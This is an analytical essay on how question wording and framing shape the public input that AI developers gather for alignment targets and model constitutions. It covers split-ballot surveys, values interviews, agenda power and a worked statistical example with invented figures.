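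The study measures how often people change their answer when a question is repeated, which gives studies of rewording a baseline. If 13% of people would change their answer to the same question next week, a researcher who finds that 13% change it after a rewording has found no framing effect. Random changes would mostly cancel out in a large sample, but they are a bigger problem when a developer trains an AI system on one person's choices or when opinion is almost evenly divided. For one controversial pair of patients, 53% of choices went to one and 47% to the other.

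Changing the answer options can affect survey results more than the passage of time does. The Moral Machine, an online game played by millions of people, asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for instance a man or a woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating the two equally, and most people chose it. A developer who had only the game's results might train a car to consider age or sex when most people would rather it didn't.

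### Considerations and rankings that survive

One reply to the sceptics is that emphasis framing brings out people's real concerns, as in Druckman's example of the planned rally. This reply works well when the aim is to list those concerns. If people object to biased hiring software only after someone describes it, developers have still learned about the objection.

Public input works less well for deciding how much each consideration should count. When honesty and kindness conflict, a chatbot needs to know which matters more, and framing can change people's judgements about that. A constitution that lists principles without ranking them only partly avoids the problem. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that such a document gives a model no way to decide which principle should come first in a particular case. The company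 or the model then has to set the weights, which the public was never asked about.

Another reply is that some rankings stay the same when questions are reworded, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In both wordings of the three PluriHarms pairs, people rated the reactor requests as the most harmful, the app requests next and the requests about executives last, even though the average for the reactor requests fell by 15 points. People also almost always repeated their own answers on the easy kidney choices. Americans' view of AI was negative in all five of Roser's polls, despite their different wordings.

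However, the rankings that survive changes in framing tend to be ones that nobody seriously doubted, such as that sabotaging a reactor is worse than asking where a banker went to university. Developers don't need a survey for those. They need help with requests that divide people, and the answers to those are less stable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, so leaving them out because the answers are unstable would discard the most useful information.

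### Whether reasons and values are steadier

Klingefjord and colleagues think developers should ask about values instead of preferences. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. In their study, 500 Americans each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about what it should consider when replying. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices in their own life until it could describe a more personal value, such as helping someone find people with more life experience.

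Participants later read short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers used the answers to map which values people considered wiser in which situations, and they propose this map as an alignment target.

Some of the results are encouraging. About 89% of participants felt well represented. When asked which values would be wise to apply to their request, they picked values from other requests about as often (38.3%) as values from the same request (38.2%). This suggests that the values were not tied to the situation that had prompted them. But the researchers mostly showed people values that resembled their own, which may have contributed to this result. Some values may also be broad enough to suit almost any request.

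Neither result shows that people would end up with the same values if they were asked a different question. The researchers chose the three requests, and an AI model conducted the interviews, wrote up the values and composed the stories. It wrote the stories so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which is itself a framing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias their method. A stronger test would be to interview people twice about the same subject, with a different opening question each time, and see whether they ended up with the same values.

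Bell and colleagues make a related case for asking people to explain their choices, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. In their example, a user typed a sentence of nonsense words and got two polite replies, and a rater preferred the longer, more detailed one. An AI model given only the choice might infer that people like detail. But the rater disliked the other reply because its request to rephrase the question in English sounded dismissive.

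Bell and colleagues' comparison shows that the reasons people give also depend on the question. People who explained their choices between real replies mostly wrote about whether a reply was direct and correct. People who were asked in general terms what principles AI should follow wrote more about fairness, safety and tone. The two groups came from different studies, so the question may not account for the whole difference. An obvious explanation for part of it is that chatbots rarely say anything dangerous in ordinary use, so people who judge ordinary replies have little reason to bring up danger. Bell and colleagues therefore built a constitution from both sources, and people preferred it to one that an AI model had inferred from choices alone.

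Wu's experiment raises a deeper doubt about the reasons people give for their choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person, who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected reply after the swap as "specific and accurate", although it contained errors. If people can sincerely defend a choice they didn't make, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled value.

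The swaps were hard to spot because the page no longer showed the two replies side by side. Some people who missed them still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they hadn't entirely forgotten it. The stakes were also low. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time. People's reasons may therefore be a better guide on subjects they care about than on a choice between two chatbot replies.

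### Targets written by experts

If developers ignored the public, they would still have to train their models to follow values that somebody would have to write down. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) make this argument for countries that want to develop their own AI models. They warn that without a deliberate constitution, these models may adopt the norms of the leading AI companies, which were not designed with any one country's laws or democratic traditions in mind.

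Company staff have their own framings. They know which failures have embarrassed the company, which ones its lawyers fear and which ones their colleagues study. If they all discuss the same risks every day, talking to each other will probably not correct that shared emphasis, just as discussion did not correct the shared emphasis in Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups. Kyrychenko and colleagues cite research finding that a Claude model trained on Anthropic's constitution tended to endorse Western views.

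Experts may be harder to sway with a particular framing, as the Harvard event on extinction suggested. But experts who answer consistently may still not represent the public, because they can be consistently wrong about what other people value.

This reply therefore defeats the argument that developers should drop public input because framing affects it. It doesn't show that public input improves a model, or how much weight that input should get. A company could give its own staff the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for the public. If both groups contradicted themselves equally often, the company would have no grounds for calling its own judgement more reliable.

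### Who writes the question

The agenda-power objection is that whoever writes the question partly chooses the answer. It is most serious when organisers have an interest in the result. A company that would rather not discuss job losses can ask only how a chatbot should speak to its users, then truthfully report that the public's main concerns are honesty and courtesy. This can happen even if every participant answers freely and the company follows their advice exactly.

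The earliest decision that Bachmann and colleagues list is whether to build the system at all. A company that asks the public for rules after it has built a model has already made that decision, and better-worded questions would not let the public make it instead.

Organisers' power over the answers is limited by how sensitive people are to framing. Someone choosing between reasonable versions of a question has little influence if the results are all within two points of each other, but can often decide which side wins if they differ by 15 points. Letting participants add their own ideas limits organisers' power further, as it did in the exercise with OpenAI, although organisers can still decide which ideas to remove.

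Bachmann and colleagues suggest that questions about the process, such as how much weight each group's preferences should get, should also be decided democratically, for instance by a council with expert advisers. This gives the public more control, but somebody must still decide who sits on the council and what to ask it. Beltoft and colleagues accept that the problem has no complete solution, because a founding process cannot get its authority from a procedure that doesn't exist yet. They think organisers should say openly who designed the process, who gave them the right to do so, and whether participants' decisions are advisory or binding. They also want constitutions to stay open to revision, so that later participants can undo early choices.

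They would also mark each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious opposition. A contested one includes both the majority's and the minority's versions, and an underdetermined one deliberately leaves the matter open until someone applies the provision. This would stop organisers from presenting a narrow majority as a consensus and show later participants what the losing side had wanted.

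The labels would miss some framing effects. A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed discussion and belongs to an identifiable group. Suppose organisers ask everyone whether AI should always protect children, and mark the provision as settled because almost everyone says yes. If they had asked whether AI should report teenagers' private conversations to their parents, the same people might have split evenly. The two sides might not be identifiable groups, and because everyone answered only the first question, organisers would have no record of the disagreement.

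Beltoft and colleagues also tested their process in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the decision-making committee acted in good faith. This is somewhat reassuring about malicious participants, but the agenda-power objection is about the organisers. Even a committee acting entirely in good faith can work through an agenda that leaves out the question most people would have wanted to ask.

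## How can organisers measure and reduce dependence on the question?

Organisers can measure how much their results depend on the question by giving different versions to different people and comparing the answers. Reducing that dependence is harder, because every remedy has a drawback and most leave some of the framing in place.

### The split ballot

A split ballot is a survey experiment in which organisers divide a sample at random and give each part a different version of a question to measure the effect of wording. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

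A split ballot can quickly show that the wording matters, but not why. NORC, an American research organisation, can test questions this way in 7 to 10 business days on a regular survey of 1,000 adults, according to its *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024). When time permits, NORC still recommends interviewing people about how they understood a question, because interviewers can notice hesitation or confusion.

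Organisers could give each group a different opening passage, followed by the same open question about their worries over AI. They should then mix all the answers together and have coders sort them by type of risk without knowing which passage each respondent read. Otherwise, the coders' expectations could create some of the differences between groups. For example, someone who writes that society is too slow to regulate AI might be worried about losing jobs or about losing control of AI, and a coder who knows that the respondent has just read about extinction is more likely to assume the second. Some answers will still reveal which passage the respondent read because they repeat phrases from it.

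Language models make sorting cheaper, but their mistakes can affect the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a large replication study, found that using models to label text led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. Newer models may do better, and organisers can check by having people sort a random sample of answers from each version of the question. Even mistakes that affect every version equally can distort a comparison. If a model misses one in five catastrophic mentions, true rates of 8% and 48% would be measured as about 6% and 38%, shrinking the gap from 40 percentage points to 32.

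Organisers can also randomise several features of an exercise at once. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, did this with AI agents that represented simulated people and discussed how to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities. Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers varied six features, including message length, speaking order and the model behind each agent. Five of the six affected how closely the final budget matched what the represented person wanted. For example, agents that spoke later had more influence.

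Simulated people can't show how strongly real ones would react. The six features also didn't include the list of priorities. On privacy, for instance, agents could fund limits on government surveillance or personal ownership of data, but they couldn't add a fifth priority to the four listed. The researchers first asked agents to draft policy statements, but switched to budgets because the simulated people were so easily satisfied with the drafts. The format of the task therefore affected how much disagreement appeared.

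### A worked example

Suppose an organiser recruits 900 people and randomly assigns 300 to each of three opening passages. Everyone then says in their own words what worries them about AI. The table shows invented results. One person can count towards more than one class.

| Class of risk voiced | Opportunity framing | Ethics framing | Existential-risk framing | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 8% | 12% | 48% | 40 points |
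| Misuse | 35% | 45% | 50% | 15 points |
| Everyday | 70% | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share in each group and n is its size. With 300 people per group, the margin is at most 8 points, when both shares are 50%. For the gap between 8% and 48%, it is about 6 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain that 40-point gap, though chance could explain the gap between 8% and 12%.

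If the organiser had given all 900 people the existential-risk passage, the result would have been about 48%, with a margin of 3 points. That margin covers only sampling error, not the effect of the passage, so organisers should report the spread between versions alongside it.

Even if framing had no effect and the true share were 50%, the highest and lowest of three groups of 300 would differ by about 5 points on average by chance. Chance differences are larger in a mini-public because people at the same table influence each other. If that influence produced a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, 300 people at tables of ten would provide only as much information as 158 people answering separately, and the largest margin of error would rise from 8 points to 11.

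People raise everyday harm most often under every framing. Its lead over misuse is 35 points under the opportunity framing and 30 under the ethics framing, but only 5 under the existential-risk framing. The margin of error for comparing two answers from the same people depends on how many gave both. If people who raise one class of risk are neither more nor less likely to raise the other, the margin is about 8 points. On that assumption, the 5-point lead could be due to chance, and so could the 7-point lead over catastrophic risk.

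| Possible conclusion | Can the organiser report it? |
|---|---|
| People voiced everyday harm most often under the opportunity and ethics framings | Yes |
| Everyday harm is the most common worry under any framing | No, its lead under the existential-risk framing is within the margin, and other framings might give a different order |
| About a third of people or more voiced misuse under all three framings | Yes |
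| 48% of the public worries about catastrophe | No, the share ranged from 8% to 48% |
| The existential-risk framing made people mention everyday harm less often | Yes, the falls of 15 and 20 points are both outside the margin |
| The existential-risk framing made people less worried about everyday harm | No, the organiser would need ratings to show this |

Whether a spread matters depends on how the organiser uses the results, as with the cutoff in Anthropic's exercise. Suppose a citizens' assembly will hold a session on any class of risk that at least 25% of people voice. Misuse and everyday harm qualify under all three framings, so their spreads make no difference. Catastrophic risk gets a session only if the organiser uses the existential-risk framing.

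### Why averaging doesn't produce a neutral answer

An organiser who wants a single figure might average the three versions, which gives 23% for catastrophic risk. Leaving out the existential-risk version would lower the average to 10%. If a second passage about extinction replaced the opportunity version and also produced 48%, the average would rise to 36%. Someone has to decide which versions to include and how much each should count.

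No wording of the question is neutral. "What worries you about AI?" assumes that people are worried. "What do you think about AI?" avoids that assumption, but some people will answer about chatbots and others about weapons. Defining AI in the question would give everyone the same subject, but the definition would also frame their answers. In a pilot survey of 250 people, the FrameWorks Institute tested five definitions, all of which described AI as a way of processing large amounts of data to find patterns or connections. Afterwards, 21% said that their understanding of AI had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious.

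Organisers can still have good reasons for choosing a particular wording. In *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us”*, the survey researcher Schuman (2012) writes that if he wanted to predict a referendum, he would match his question to the wording on the ballot. A company deciding whether to release an AI system could similarly describe that decision and its likely consequences in its question. It would then have to show that the question is relevant, which is easier than showing that it is neutral.

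Schuman rejects both "survey fundamentalism", which treats percentages as a literal picture of public opinion, and "survey cynicism", which treats polls as worthless because clever wording can produce any result. The worked example gives reasons to reject both, since the 48% isn't simply the public's view, but everyday harm wasn't rare under any of the three framings.

Organisers who can't afford a split ballot can compare existing polls with different wordings, as Roser did, but this can't separate the effect of wording from the effects of different samples and dates.

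### Asking before informing

One of the simplest remedies is to ask an open question before showing people any list. Pew usually puts open questions near the start of a survey because people who have already answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from them. After the 2008 presidential election, it asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote, giving five options to some and no list to others. The economy was the choice of 58% of people who heard the options, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Among people without a list, 43% gave an answer outside the five options, compared with 8% of those who heard them.

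Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, also found in an experiment that open answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. But they are harder and more expensive to analyse, and many people skip the question. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that between 3% and just over 50% of people don't answer on its panel. If more people leave the box blank after one framing than after another, the groups are no longer strictly comparable, so organisers should report how many people skipped each version.

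People may also leave out answers that embarrass them. Rethink Priorities suggested this might explain why few Britons named AI as a cause of extinction. *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* describes an experiment in which 608 entrepreneurs in Ethiopia explained why they didn't use certain business practices. Those who chose from a list gave more reasons, including more socially undesirable ones, than those who answered in their own words. Organisers should therefore ask the open question first, then offer the list, and report the two sets of answers separately.

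Interviewers can also separate points that people raise unprompted from ideas they merely endorse after the interviewer introduces them. *The Evidence*, a 2026 account of interviews about Canadian democracy, makes this distinction. The same method would help in a mini-public, where a facilitator may be the first to mention a risk.

In group discussions, the first speaker can set the direction. To limit this, Anthis and colleagues had an AI agent interview each person alone before the discussion. The interview wasn't one of the six features they randomised, so their experiment doesn't show how much it helps. An assembly could ask its members to write down their worries before they read the briefing, which would take little time and leave a record of their earlier views.

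### Balanced materials and both alternatives

Balanced materials give people reasons on more than one side of a subject, but they still direct attention to that subject, so an assembly that hears a fair debate about extinction may hear nothing about privacy. The balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made people mention job losses more often, and attendees at the Harvard event raised their estimates of extinction risk even though they heard counterarguments.

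Schuman describes a stricter way to achieve balance. A medical research society in Michigan wanted to measure public support for using animals from pounds in experiments. Schuman, who then directed the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, agreed to run the survey only if an opponent helped to write it. The two sides agreed on most of the wording but not on two questions, so Schuman tested both sides' versions in split ballots. The wording made little difference to the answers on one question but a clear difference on the other, and the two sides then had to decide how to report that result.

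An AI company could write its questions together with its critics in the same way. This would take time and a mediator whom everyone trusts. It would also be harder with AI than with laboratory animals, because people who campaign about extinction, bias or jobs may disagree with each other as much as with the company.

Organisers can also ask about the harms of both building a system and not building it, as *Particip-AI* did. This brings out reasons that a question about building alone would miss, but it makes the survey longer, and the first answer can influence the second. Randomising the order spreads this influence evenly but does not eliminate it, according to Pew Research Center. Organisers must say what "not building" means, since a permanent ban, a two-year delay and a rival company building the system instead would have very different consequences.

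### Participants' agendas and later answers

Participants can correct an organiser's omissions if they can add topics themselves. Salganik and Levy's website lets them do this online. It has hosted more than 10,000 surveys, and each new one costs almost nothing to run. Participants may add popular ideas that the organisers missed, but the seed statements may still influence what they add. Organisers may also keep a veto, as in New York's survey, where the mayor's office had to approve each idea before anyone could vote on it. In a face-to-face assembly, choosing the agenda uses up meeting time, and members new to AI may not know which topics are missing.

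Organisers can ask the same people again later to see which worries last. They could repeat the original framing for half of them, to measure how often answers change anyway, and use a different framing for the rest. If 13% of the first half and 30% of the second change their answer, the new framing accounts for about 17 percentage points. This requires a second round of interviews, some people will drop out, and news between rounds may change opinions in both halves. The method of asking should also stay the same. When Pew moved from telephone to online surveys between about 2014 and 2020, some of its trends shifted, especially on sensitive topics.

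### Publishing the framing

Publishing the materials lets other people judge how much the answers depend on the question, though it doesn't reduce that dependence. Pew publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with the results, and the FrameWorks Institute prints the messages it tested. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, reports averages, group sizes and confidence intervals separately for two framings, one with a fixed date and one with a fixed probability.

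For a public vote on statements, organisers should also publish the seed statements and any statements they removed, with reasons. Otherwise readers may assume that a missing view was unpopular. The main drawback is that someone has to check and redact the removed statements, since some will be abusive or contain personal information.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to document public decision-making about AI. Its Democracy Levels run from 0, where a company or government decides alone, to 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult people. The paper also includes a Democratic System Card, a form for assessing the quality of a process under 13 headings, such as representation, deliberation and accountability.

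The card has no field for framing. The closest heading is legibility, which covers whether outsiders can find, understand and verify information about the process, including the "reasons and inputs" behind decisions. An organiser could list every prompt and removed statement there, but the card doesn't require it. The robustness heading covers low turnout and manipulation, but not whether a different question would have changed the result. The editable *Democratic System Card Template* has the same gaps.

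Ovadya and colleagues fill in a card for an invented British citizens' assembly on the question "How should the UK address the risks of AI persuasion?" They include the question in the general description and acknowledge under "representation" that the organisers initially structured the agenda. The card therefore shows readers that the assembly was about risks, and about persuasion in particular, but not who chose persuasion over unemployment or loss of control, or whether anyone considered asking about benefits.

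An extra heading for framing would fill most of this gap. It could include the exact question, who wrote it, the alternatives they rejected, the briefing, the seed statements, any statements that were removed, and the results of any split ballot. Organisers would already have most of this material, but they would have to start recording the questions they rejected.
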